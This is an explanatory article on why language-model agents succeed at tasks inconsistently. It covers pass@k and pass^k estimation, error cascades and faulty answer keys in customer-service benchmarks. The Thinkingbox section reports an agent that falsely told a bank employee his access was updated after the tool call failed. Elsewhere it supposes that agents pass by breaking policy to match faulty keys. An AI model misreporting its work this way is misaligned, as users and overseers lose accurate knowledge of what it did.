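# The capability-consistency gap and error cascades in deployed language-model agents

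## What it means to be able to do a task and to do it every time

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a database lookup or a message, and reads the result before choosing the next. Companies use these agents to change bookings, exchange goods and issue refunds for customers. An agent can often complete a task on one attempt and fail the same task on the next.

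A customer wants to move a reservation to the cheapest economy itinerary on the following day, with the refund going to the original payment method. On a good run, the agent finds the reservation, lists the change, gets a "yes" and updates the booking. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) includes an excerpt from a bad run. The agent asked for confirmation, and the customer gave it, adding that the refund should go to the original payment method and not to a gift card. The agent correctly replied that the gift card was the original payment method and that $2,580 would go back to it, but it never updated the booking.

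Agents often succeed at a task on one run and fail it on another. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) ran twelve models three times each on 73 aircraft-emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit. In 268 of the 876 model-task pairs (30.6%), the model both succeeded and failed. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) found mixed results in 515 pairs across 22 models and 108 tool-use tasks, or roughly one in five. Three runs will miss many such cases, since an agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

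This fact has become part of a larger claim that the ability to do a task does not imply consistency in doing it, that early deviations compound into later errors, and that the resulting unreliability holds back deployment. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Baidu and Tsinghua University, makes all three points in the passage that contains the phrase "capability-consistency gap", but the measurements there cover only consistency, and it asserts the rest. An agent can be inconsistent without compounding errors if it slips only at the last step on some runs. Errors can also compound in a perfectly consistent agent, if it makes the same ruinous early mistake on every run.

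### How an agent handles a request

A run, or trial, is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from a fresh start. In a customer-service task, the model begins with the company's policy, a list of tools and the customer's first message. A tool is a function that the surrounding software can execute, such as a flight search or a cancellation. At each step, the model writes either a message to the customer or a tool call. The software executes the call and adds the result to the record, which the model rereads before choosing its next action. The run ends when the customer has finished or the agent reaches a step limit. The full record of actions and results, in order, is called the trajectory.

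Some tools only look things up, while others perform state-changing actions, which alter a record or the outside world. Those changes remain whatever the agent does next. Stored state also determines whether a run succeeded. In an example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents by the AI developer Anthropic, a transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

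Runs of the same task differ partly because the model samples its output. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one at random according to the probabilities it computes for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how often it chooses something other than the most likely token. Each choice affects the ones after it, so one different word early on can lead to a different tool call later. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories of agents repairing software and found that a score based on one run per task moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely token. Customers also add variation, because two people with the same problem word it differently.

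### Three measures of success

The simplest measure, pass@1, is the average success rate on a single attempt. Researchers measure capability with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and consistency with pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. Both are averaged over tasks. If an agent solves a particular task with probability p and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and succeeds every time with probability p^k.

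The standard way of estimating pass@k comes from code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Counting the best of a hundred is fair when automatic tests can pick out the working program, and the paper described the measure as the score of an oracle that already knows the tests. An airline customer has no oracle to choose among an agent's attempts, and a refund sent to the wrong place is still misdirected even if another attempt would have gone right. For this reason, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, proposed pass^k.

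The capability-consistency gap is pass@k minus pass^k, which is how *TRACE* (2026) computes it for in-car assistants. The gap is always zero at k = 1 and never shrinks as k grows, so a reported gap is hard to interpret without its k.

Two imaginary agents both have a pass@1 of 80%. Agent A always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth. Agent B solves each task 80% of the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
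|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | 99.9997% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 16.8% |
| Gap at k = 8 | 0 points | 83.2 points |

The average does not distinguish agents A and B, although they are the two extremes of consistency. For any agent with a pass@1 of p, pass^k is at most p, as with agent A, and at least p^k, as with agent B. Anthropic's example, in which a 75% success rate per trial gives a 42% chance of passing all three trials, describes an agent like B. Agent A's chance would stay at 75% for any number of trials.

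Real agents fall between A and B. In *AeroCopilotBench*, qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash had almost the same success rate, 0.589 and 0.594, but their pass^3 was 0.507 and 0.425. If each model had the same chance of success on every task, both would have had a pass^3 of about 0.21. So both models behave more like agent A than agent B, especially qwen3.7-max. Their pass^3 scores differ by only six tasks out of 73, which is weak evidence for ranking one above the other.

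Pass^k measures how reliably an agent repeats the same task k times, so it doesn't predict how the agent will do with k customers who bring different tasks. If eight customers each bring a task at random from the pool, the chance that the agent succeeds with all eight is 0.8 to the eighth power, or 16.8%, for both agent A and agent B. Over a thousand customers, each agent fails about 200. But testers can find the tasks agent A fails and send them to a human, because they are always the same fifth of the pool, whereas agent B can fail on any task.

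### Estimating the measures from a few runs

Nobody observes p directly. A tester runs a task n times and counts c successes. The tempting shortcut is to put c/n in place of p, but the results are biased, as Chen and colleagues showed for pass@k. The unbiased estimates, which Yao and colleagues give side by side, are:

- for pass^k: C(c,k) / C(n,k)
- for pass@k: 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula is the share of selections of k recorded runs that contain only successes. The second is one minus the share that contain only failures. Any selection of k separate runs is a fair trial of k attempts, so the average over all selections is an unbiased estimate. The tester then averages the results over tasks.

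Right in expectation can still mean wildly off for one task. Suppose the true success rate is 80%, so that the true pass^8 is 16.8%, and a tester makes ten runs:

| Successes in ten runs | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Shortcut, (c/10)^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
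| Average over all results | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased estimate equals the true value on average, but it is close to that value only when there are nine successes, which happens about a quarter of the time. The shortcut equals the true value when there are eight successes, but on average it is far too high.

Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) use this same case, eight successes in ten, in *AgentWorld*, a testing framework from PayPal. They conclude that eight users in a row have only a 2.2% chance of all having a good experience. The calculation is correct, but the interpretation is wrong, because 2.2% is a single noisy estimate and applies to one repeated task. Their own data show how noisy such estimates are. They ran a customer-support agent sixteen times on each combination of a task and a simulated personality. On checking refund eligibility, pass^8 ranged from 0.50 down to 0.23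 across personalities. A single extra failure accounts for that whole range, since fifteen successes in sixteen give 0.50 and fourteen give 0.23. Averaging over many tasks makes the estimate more stable.

### Inconsistency and consistent failure

A low pass^k can mean that an agent fails the same tasks every time or that it fails different ones from run to run. Comparing pass^k with pass@k distinguishes the two cases. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages. For most of them, extra attempts did not recover the performance lost outside English, because the same scenarios failed every time. Claude Opus 4.7 was the exception, since it could still solve many of the scenarios outside English, but much less reliably. Its scores were 14.0 points lower than in English at pass@1, 9.1 points lower at pass@3, and 17.5 points lower at pass^3.

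The same contrast appears in the individual steps of a task. When a model in *AeroCopilotBench* left out a required step and failed, the testers checked whether it had carried out that step in either of its other two runs of the task. It had done so for 44.4% to 89.2% of the omitted steps, depending on the model. A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain those omissions.

An agent can fail consistently because the task is broken, which Anthropic says is the most likely explanation when a strong model scores zero over many trials.

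Guessing produces the same gap that TRACE interprets as latent competence, which the model has but cannot apply reliably. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to grant or refuse a refund would have a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%, with no competence at all.

Arithmetic also explains part of the gap's behaviour. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults such as timeouts into agents' tools and found that pass@3 stayed fairly stable while pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. The paper takes this as evidence that capability does not imply consistency. But a single modest loss of reliability is enough to produce both results. If an agent's success rate on every task drops from 90% to 80%, pass@3 falls by less than one point and pass^3 by about 22.

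### What counts as a cascade

An error cascade is a sequence in which one mistake makes later steps wrong because they build on it. Yao and colleagues give a clear example. A customer of a simulated shop opened by asking about "a couple of exchanges" on a delivered order, and the items turned out to be a keyboard and a thermostat. The shop's policy allowed one exchange call per order and required the agent to collect all the items first. The agent, running on GPT-4o, exchanged only the keyboard. That call changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested", so the system rejected the agent's later attempt to exchange the thermostat. The first mistake, meaning the earliest step that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, was the keyboard call.

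The agent then passed the customer to a human with a note that listed the order's status as still "delivered". This was a different kind of error, because the tool's reply to the keyboard exchange had already shown the agent the new status. Several errors in one trajectory may be a cascade, unrelated slips, or a mixture, and the remedy depends on which. Catching the first mistake stops a cascade, but it doesn't prevent unrelated errors, such as misquoting a baggage allowance and later entering the wrong date.

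*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, counts a step as a cascade error only if it is reasonable in itself, uses an earlier wrong result, and would probably come out right if someone corrected that result.

*ReCAPA* (2026) offers a looser statistical measure, the error propagation rate, which is the probability of an error k steps after a mistake minus the probability of an error k steps after a correct step. A rate of 0.4 at three steps means that an error is 40 percentage points more likely three steps after a mistake than three steps after a correct step. The measure can distinguish an agent that recovers from its mistakes from one that keeps making more, even when their success rates are equal. Because a confusing task will also produce clusters of errors, the measure can't establish that one error caused another.

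Many of an agent's mistakes have no lasting effect. For *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every local error in 50 failed trajectories and found 381, between seven and eight per run. One error in each run was classed as critical, meaning the earliest step whose correction could have turned the failure into a success. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 61.9%, while 31.4% persisted to the end. The remaining 6.6% were never repaired but had no effect on later steps, as when an agent miscounted four search results as two and no later decision depended on the count. Every one of these runs failed, so the sample leaves out runs in which an agent makes a mistake and still completes the task.

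Qi and colleagues also located the critical error in a larger set of failed runs, most of them in customer service. It often occurred in the middle of the run or later. Agents gather information in their opening steps and make the decisive choices afterwards. A mistake near the end can ruin a task, but few steps remain for it to affect.

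## τ-bench: simulated airline and shop customers

τ-bench, the test for which Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, puts an agent at the service desk of an imaginary airline or online shop, with 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks.

In one airline task, a customer named Ethan Martin complains about a delayed flight. The customer is simulated by a second language model, which works from written instructions the agent never sees. The airline's policy allows a travel certificate as a gesture for a delay only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and Martin doesn't want to do either. The agent should therefore look up the account and the reservation, confirm the facts and send no certificate.

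Each task's answer key is a list of tool calls. When the conversation ends, the software runs these calls on a fresh copy of the company's database and compares the result with the database the agent left. In some tasks the agent must also have told the customer a particular fact, such as a total price. Only these checks affect the result, so the agent can look up as many records as it likes and make its changes in any order that leads to the same final state. In Martin's task, an agent could pass by ignoring him, because the correct final state is the unchanged database.

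The test was hard for the agents of 2024. Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks and about 35% at the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was about 25%. If all the shop tasks had been equally hard, eight independent attempts would all have succeeded less than 2% of the time. So GPT-4o must have solved a sizeable group of tasks nearly every time, and the drop from 61% to 25% came from tasks it solved only on some runs.

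### Errors in the answer keys

The original answer key for Ethan Martin's complaint wrongly included a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy and issuing a certificate for exactly that amount. *SABER*, a 2025 Amazon paper by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, corrected the keys of 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 shop tasks after a manual review of every task. One airline key included a charge for bags that should have been free. Another had the agent cancel a reservation before the customer had agreed to it. A shop key had the agent exchange an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids.

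Cuadron and colleagues also judged the instructions to the simulated user too vague in 31 airline tasks and 53 shop tasks. In one task, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and only one matches the answer key.

By the paper's estimate, the errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. If all 24 faulty airline tasks had been impossible, the limit would have been 52%. Some of the errors were harmless. One airline correction only removes unrelated searches and a calculation from the key, and these could not have changed the final database. At least five of the 18 shop corrections are similarly minor. They replace one lookup tool with another, delete a sum, or allow the agent to change two separate orders in either sequence. Even so, Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a public leaderboard, now offers a version that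 leaves out all 24 faulty airline tasks and keeps the other 26.

Faulty keys affect measured consistency in different ways. When the key requires a policy violation, as in Martin's case, a careful agent fails on every run, which lowers pass@k and pass^k equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. But when the key accepts only one of several equally good outcomes, it makes harmless variation look like unreliability. One airline key accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected the same booking with three free bags, although both were valid. An agent that chose each version half the time would have a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6% on this task without ever making a mistake. A shop key required "no longer needed" as the reason for a cancellation when "ordered by mistake" was just as acceptable.

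Cuadron and colleagues reported averages over three runs and no pass^k, so the effect of their corrections on the gap is unknown. The averages themselves moved a lot:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

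GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks in the corrected version, possibly because an agent that follows the policy closely is marked wrong most often when the answer keys contradict it. The corrected version also gives the simulated user fuller instructions, so clearer requests may explain part of the improvement.

### Wrong changes and wrong lookups

In the same paper, Cuadron and colleagues examined which of an agent's actions are associated with failure. They compared each run with a successful reference run of the same task and separately counted how many more or fewer state-changing actions and lookups the agent made. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each extra deviation of one type reduced the odds of success, holding the other type fixed.

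| Model | Tasks | Reduction in odds per state-changing deviation | Reduction in odds per lookup deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Airline | 87% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 96% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Shop | 92% | 9% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Airline | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Shop | 55% | 2% |

For an agent with an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, a 96% reduction in the odds lowers the chance to 14%, and a 19% reduction lowers it to 76%. For GPT-5 on both sets of tasks, and for Qwen3 in the shop, the effect of lookups was too small to distinguish from zero. State-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of all steps.

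The contrast is large, but much of it follows from the scoring rule. τ-bench scores a run by the final state of its database, which an extra refund changes but an extra search doesn't, so the regression result partly reflects how success is defined.

The regression also counts actions without accounting for their content. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind the Princeton leaderboard, lists an airline run in which Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. If the agent and the reference run each made one purchase, the agent's deviation is zero despite these errors.

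A more serious problem for studying cascades is that the regression is poor evidence about where failures begin. If an agent picks the wrong reservation during its lookups and then cancels it, the first mistake was in the lookups, but the regression would link the failure to the cancellation, if it detected it at all. The result is still good evidence about where failures become hard to undo. Cuadron and colleagues define a "decisive deviation" causally, as the earliest divergence that turns a success into a failure, but the regression doesn't test this because it compares finished runs. A direct test would replay the same run with and without the suspect action.

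SABER is a safeguard that adds checks before state-changing actions. A second model describes the intended change in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. SABER also inserts a reminder of the relevant rules and summarises the earlier conversation so that the agent sees only the parts that bear on the current request. On the corrected tasks, Qwen3's success rate rose from 58.5% to 78.2% for the airline and from 66.9% to 77.7% for the shop. GPT-5 gained 3.1 points for the airline and 1.6 for the shop. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 8.2 points for the airline but lost 1.3 for the shop.

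The weakest agent therefore benefited most. The confirmation step also relies on a simulated user that can compare the proposed change with its instructions. A real customer may say yes without reading the message closely.

### Customers who operate tools

In the original test, the customer can only talk. *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) added a telephone company whose customers have their own tools. A customer without mobile data can check the status bar of a simulated phone or switch off airplane mode, and the agent can enable roaming from the company's side. Neither can see or do everything, so the agent has to talk the customer through part of the repair. The run succeeds if the phone works at the end. The researchers generated 2,285 tasks by combining small faults and selected 114 for the test.

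GPT-4.1 had a pass^1 of 74% on the shop tasks, 56% on the airline tasks and 34% on the new telecom tasks. Its telecom score was 18 points higher when it had all the tools and no customer to guide, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 25 points higher under the same conditions. Pass^k fell as k grew, even though Barres and colleagues ran both the agent and the simulated user at temperature zero. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it fell faster on the telecom tasks than on the airline tasks, despite similar scores at k = 1.

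Success also fell as tasks required more actions, and it came close to zero beyond seven. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but the agents might also have failed because the problems in longer tasks were harder to diagnose, even without early mistakes. Longer tasks combined more faults, and many of them involved picture messages, where the agent may first have to repair the phone's basic service.

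The simulated customers in the telecom tasks also vary. One is a 41-year-old office administrator who follows instructions patiently, and another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms baffling. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. They did no better, and sometimes worse, when the simulated user had no description. Because each task had only one kind of customer, these comparisons mix the effect of the customer with the difficulty of the task.

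### LOGIGEN: training for the test

Zeng and colleagues built LOGIGEN to generate practice tasks for training better agents for τ²-bench. It works in three stages. First, a language model writes a company policy and turns its rules into database constraints, so the database rejects forbidden bookings. The second stage fills the database with awkward starting points, such as a resource one booking short of its limit. In the third, two models play a client and a consultant who work towards a goal, and the final state of the database becomes the answer key. The database has accepted every change in that key, so the key can't break any rule that the database enforces. This prevents many errors of the kind that Cuadron and colleagues found in τ-bench.

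The system produced more than 20,000 tasks in eight fields, including travel, retail and telecom support. The starting model, Qwen3-32B, scored 40.7% on τ²-bench. After supervised fine-tuning to imitate 20,000 successful runs by a stronger model, it scored 77.5%.

Zeng and colleagues trained another version on only about 3,000 such runs, and it scored 62.7%. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and receives rewards. It was rewarded for actions that brought the database closer to the correct final state and penalized for actions that the database rejected. This raised its score to 79.5%, only two points above the earlier version trained by imitation alone. For a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, the same combination had no overall advantage over imitation alone (71.8% against 72.1%).

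The evidence for the gap comes from the supervised 32B model, whose pass^k on the shop tasks fell from 81.6% at k = 1 to 56.1% at k = 4. (The same paper's main results give 82.0% at k = 1.) If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the figure at k = 4 would be 44.3%, so the tasks must differ in difficulty.

Faulty answer keys alone could account for that difference. According to Cuadron and colleagues, τ²-bench inherited the errors in the shop tasks. If 8% of those tasks were impossible, as the estimated ceiling of 92% implies, and the rest were all equally hard, the agent would have to succeed on 88.7% of its attempts at the sound tasks to score 81.6% overall. Its pass^4 over the whole set would then be 56.9%, within a point of the measured value. The real tasks surely vary in other ways, but a uniform failure rate of about one in nine on the sound tasks would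 be enough to produce the curve.

Zeng and colleagues instead attribute the fall to error cascades, but they don't test this explanation. They count how often each task succeeded without locating the first mistake in any failed run, checking whether later errors depended on it, or correcting it to see whether the run would then succeed.

### The simulated user's mistakes

The simulated customer is also a source of variation in these runs. For τ²-bench, annotators read 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. They found mistakes by the simulated customer in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the shop conversations and 16% of the telecom conversations. Most of these did no harm, but the simulated customer made the task impossible to complete in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the shop conversations and 6% of the telecom conversations. *SEATauBench*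 (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, uses a language model to label such mistakes. The categories include ending the conversation too early, contradicting an earlier statement and inventing a detail that isn't in the instructions, such as a postcode.

Mistakes at these rates could account for a lot of measured inconsistency. If the simulated user ruined 12% of shop conversations at random, a flawless agent would have a pass^1 of 88% and a pass^4 of 60%. The second figure is only slightly above the 56.1% that Zeng and colleagues measured, although they used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the customer.

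The real effect is probably smaller. Two later agents, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, scored 99.3% and 98.2% on the telecom tasks with GPT-4.1 still playing the customer. Scores that high would be nearly impossible if the simulated user still ruined 6% of telecom conversations. The original estimate came from just three conversations out of 50, and the simulated user may also make fewer mistakes when the agent is clearer. Some of the mistakes may recur on the same tasks, for instance where the instructions are confusing, and the agent would then fail those tasks consistently.

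The choice of simulated user can also change which agent scores higher. Zeng and colleagues trained two copies of an agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer, at a temperature of 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other. The copy trained with the more predictable customer earned higher rewards in training, and its test scores held up as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. But it had adapted to that particular customer's behavior. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, its score on the shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, and the other copy eventually overtook it.

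Small differences between published scores are hard to interpret because developers use different simulated users. Gemini 3 Pro's τ²-bench score comes from conversations with another copy of Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5's comes from conversations with GPT-4.1.

None of these results isolates the variation that the simulated user adds. A closer test would run the telecom tasks repeatedly with and without a customer and compare how fast pass^k falls as k grows. Barres and colleagues made that comparison for pass^1, which shows how much having a customer lowers the success rate on a single attempt.

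### Scores in 2026

Sierra, which sells customer-service agents and maintains the test, released *τ³-Bench* (2026) with corrections to the older tasks. Many of the corrections came from Amazon's audit and several from Anthropic. The release also added spoken conversations and banking tasks.

The bank's agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 internal documents before it can act. To handle a disputed payment, it may need to find the right procedure, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. GPT-5.2, the best model when the benchmark was released, succeeded on about 25% of the banking tasks. Even when agents received exactly the documents they needed, the best result was only about 40%, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules. Sierra noted that some lower-scoring models were much more consistent across repeated trials than higher-scoring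 ones.

The spoken version offers a plausible example of a cascade. Sierra reports that once a voice agent mishears a customer's name or email address, everything that follows fails, because the agent can't open the account. However, the agent can recover by asking the customer to spell the name again. According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the best voice agent succeeded on 30% of tasks in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents.

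On the older tasks, pass^1 has risen a long way since τ²-bench appeared:

| Agent | Telecom | Shop | Airline | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 34% | 74% | 56% | – |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 (early 2026) | 99.3% | 88.6% | 76.5% | – |
| Kolibri-1 (October 2026) | 94.7% | 69.9% | 76.7% | 38.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (October 2026) | – | – | 80.2% | – |

The LongCat scores come from the comparison by Zeng and colleagues. The scores for Kolibri-1, an Aleph Alpha model, come from LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page, which tracks published results. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* on 22 October 2026. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, runs the test mainly to compare the companies that host them, so its setup may differ from those used for the other scores.

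Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) describe τ²-bench as increasingly saturated, meaning that top scores are too high to separate the best agents. This is true of the telecom tasks. In the shop, the score of 88.6% is close to the 92% that Cuadron and colleagues considered the limit before the corrections. The airline tasks are harder to judge because several agents have passed the supposed limit of 70%, including Gemini 3 Pro with 73.0% on τ²-bench. Either that estimate was too low, or agents sometimes match a faulty answer key by breaking the policy in the way the key requires. Scores on the banking tasks are still far from any ceiling.

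The scores in the table are all for single attempts, but they still limit the possible values of pass^k. An agent that succeeds on 99.3% of single attempts at the telecom tasks must have a pass^4 of at least 97.2%, a drop of less than three points. For Claude Fable 5 on the airline tasks, pass^4 could be anywhere from 41% to 80%.

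## Thinkingbox: twenty attempts at each of 507 business tasks

Measuring pass^k takes repeated runs, because single-attempt scores leave it largely undetermined. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models twenty times on each of 507 tasks, or 10,140 runs per model. The Microsoft-led project produced both the test, Thinkingbox-Bench, and the software that runs it, Thinkingbox.

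The tasks take place at five fictional companies: an online shop, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consultancy. At the bank and the consultancy, the agent helps employees with IT and personnel requests instead of serving customers. Each company has its own databases, tools and written policy. The policies range from 945 words at the shop to 3,684 at the hotel firm. A typical task takes between four and nine actions. Li and colleagues modelled the tasks on confidential records of real support cases but invented all the people and data. They don't claim the mix of tasks is representative of office work.

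GPT-5.4-mini plays the user. It starts with a fixed message and has a list of further facts, such as an email address, that it is instructed to give only when the agent asks. It stays cooperative, never changes its goal, and can send at most ten follow-up messages.

When the conversation ends, the software compares the company's databases with the only final state accepted as correct. The run fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message, for instance for confidential information about a hotel. In the other 477 tasks, what the agent tells the user does not affect the result, so an agent that makes the right changes but describes them wrongly still passes.

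### An access request at the bank

In one task, a bank employee named Daniel Wright asks for help upgrading his access to an internal application called the Admin Panel. On a failed run, the agent searched the policy and asked for his email address, his current access and a reason. Wright replied that he had read-only access and had just been promoted to Lead. The agent confirmed his role and read-only access, then tried to grant him write access. The system rejected the call because Wright already had access to the application. The agent still told him it had updated his access, and ended the conversation.

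The correct procedure was to revoke the old access, grant and verify the new level, and record the change in a support ticket. The database check showed that both the new access record and the ticket were missing.

Anyone who read only the agent's final message would have thought this run succeeded. Microsoft's announcement of the test describes a similar failure, where an agent confirms a special request for a hotel booking but the field for it remains empty. Such failures are common. In 80.9% of the 79,853 failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, across 12 models, the agent made at least one state-changing call and finished normally.

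### How success is spread over tasks

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 (16.2%) | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 102 (20.1%) | 58 |
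| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 84.81% | 11.75% | 44 (8.7%) | 77 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 resemble the imaginary agents A and B. They have almost the same pass@1, but Astra got the same result in all twenty runs on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only a fifth. This consistency moves Astra from fifth on pass@1 to second on pass^20. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but solved few of them in all twenty runs.

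With twenty runs per task, the capability-consistency gap at k = 20 is the share of tasks on which a model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. It is 25% for Astra, 32% for Claude Opus 5, 66% for GPT-5.4 and 80% for Kimi-K3. Even an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has an 18% chance of failing at least once in twenty runs. But most of the mixed results involve more than an occasional failure. On the tasks where their results varied, Astra succeeded on about 50% of runs and Kimi-K3 on about 55%.

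The models also differ in how much of their failure comes from inconsistency. Tasks that a model never passed account for 70% of failed runs for Astra, 62% for Claude Opus 5, 26% for GPT-5.4 and 14% for Kimi-K3. If each model always passed the tasks it had passed at least once, Kimi-K3 would avoid most of its failures, but Astra would still fail 29% of the tasks. As with agent A, though, testing would show which of Astra's tasks to give to a person.

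Kimi-K3 failed only 31 tasks on every run, so at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed are possible, since Kimi-K3 passed them at least once. Astra could still fail some tasks consistently because the answer key allows only one reading of an ambiguous policy and Astra always chooses the other. Such cases should be rare, because Li and colleagues reviewed every task by hand and excluded those with several defensible outcomes.

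Technical faults, by contrast, lower the scores, because the test counts a crashed run as a failure. In a sample of 9,157 conversations from 15 models, 63 (about 0.7%) ended in a technical error. At that rate, a flawless agent would have a pass^20 of about 87%.

The gap also depends on the kind of work. Li and colleagues used the same software to test eight of the models on short Python problems, with five attempts at each. GPT-5.4 solved 97.0% of the problems at least once and 88.4% every time. That gap of 8.6 points is much smaller than the 66 points on the business tasks, although five attempts are a weaker test of consistency than twenty.

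### Why the published pass^20 is too high

For most models, the published pass^20 is the average across tasks of the observed success rate raised to the twentieth power. The unbiased estimate from twenty runs is the share of tasks that the model passed all twenty times. A task with nineteen successes adds 0.36 of a task to the published total but nothing to the unbiased one. GPT-5.2 passed 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) every time, but its published score is 11.75%. The correction lowers GPT-5.6-sol's score the most, from 22.0% to 16.2%.

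Li and colleagues acknowledge the bias. They chose the shortcut because the unbiased estimate gives zero to any task with even one failure, so it barely separates models on difficult tasks. A smaller k would have avoided the problem. For example, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 gives partial credit to a task with nineteen successes in twenty attempts.

Claude Opus 5 appears to be an exception. Its published 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507, which the shortcut would produce only if none of its 160 mixed tasks had 17, 18 or 19 successes. That is very unlikely, so this score probably comes from the unbiased formula. The published scores put Opus 5 0.6 points ahead of Astra, but counting both models the same way gives it a lead of ten tasks, or 2.0 points.

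### Error bars when runs share a task

Twenty runs of one task are much less informative than single runs of twenty different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out what this means for error bars. They treat the tasks as a random draw from a larger population, and the runs as random draws within each task. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

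(variance of the true success rates across tasks + average of p(1 − p)/N) / M,

where p is the true success rate on a task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Extra tasks shrink both.

In the paper's worked example, a simulated agent attempts each of 20 tasks 20 times and succeeds on 48.25% of runs. If a tester treats the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks, the standard error comes out as 2.5 percentage points instead of the correct 7.3.

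The same mistake would seriously understate the uncertainty in Thinkingbox's results. Treating Claude Opus 5's 10,140 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.47 points, but Li and colleagues, who account for the grouping of runs by task, report 1.91. The difference of about one point between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 on pass@1 could therefore easily be due to chance.

This kind of uncertainty is larger for more consistent models. Astra's standard error is 2.03 points and Kimi-K3's is 1.55, although their averages are nearly equal. Astra's score depends heavily on which tasks are in the test, and repeating those tasks adds little information about how it would do on others.

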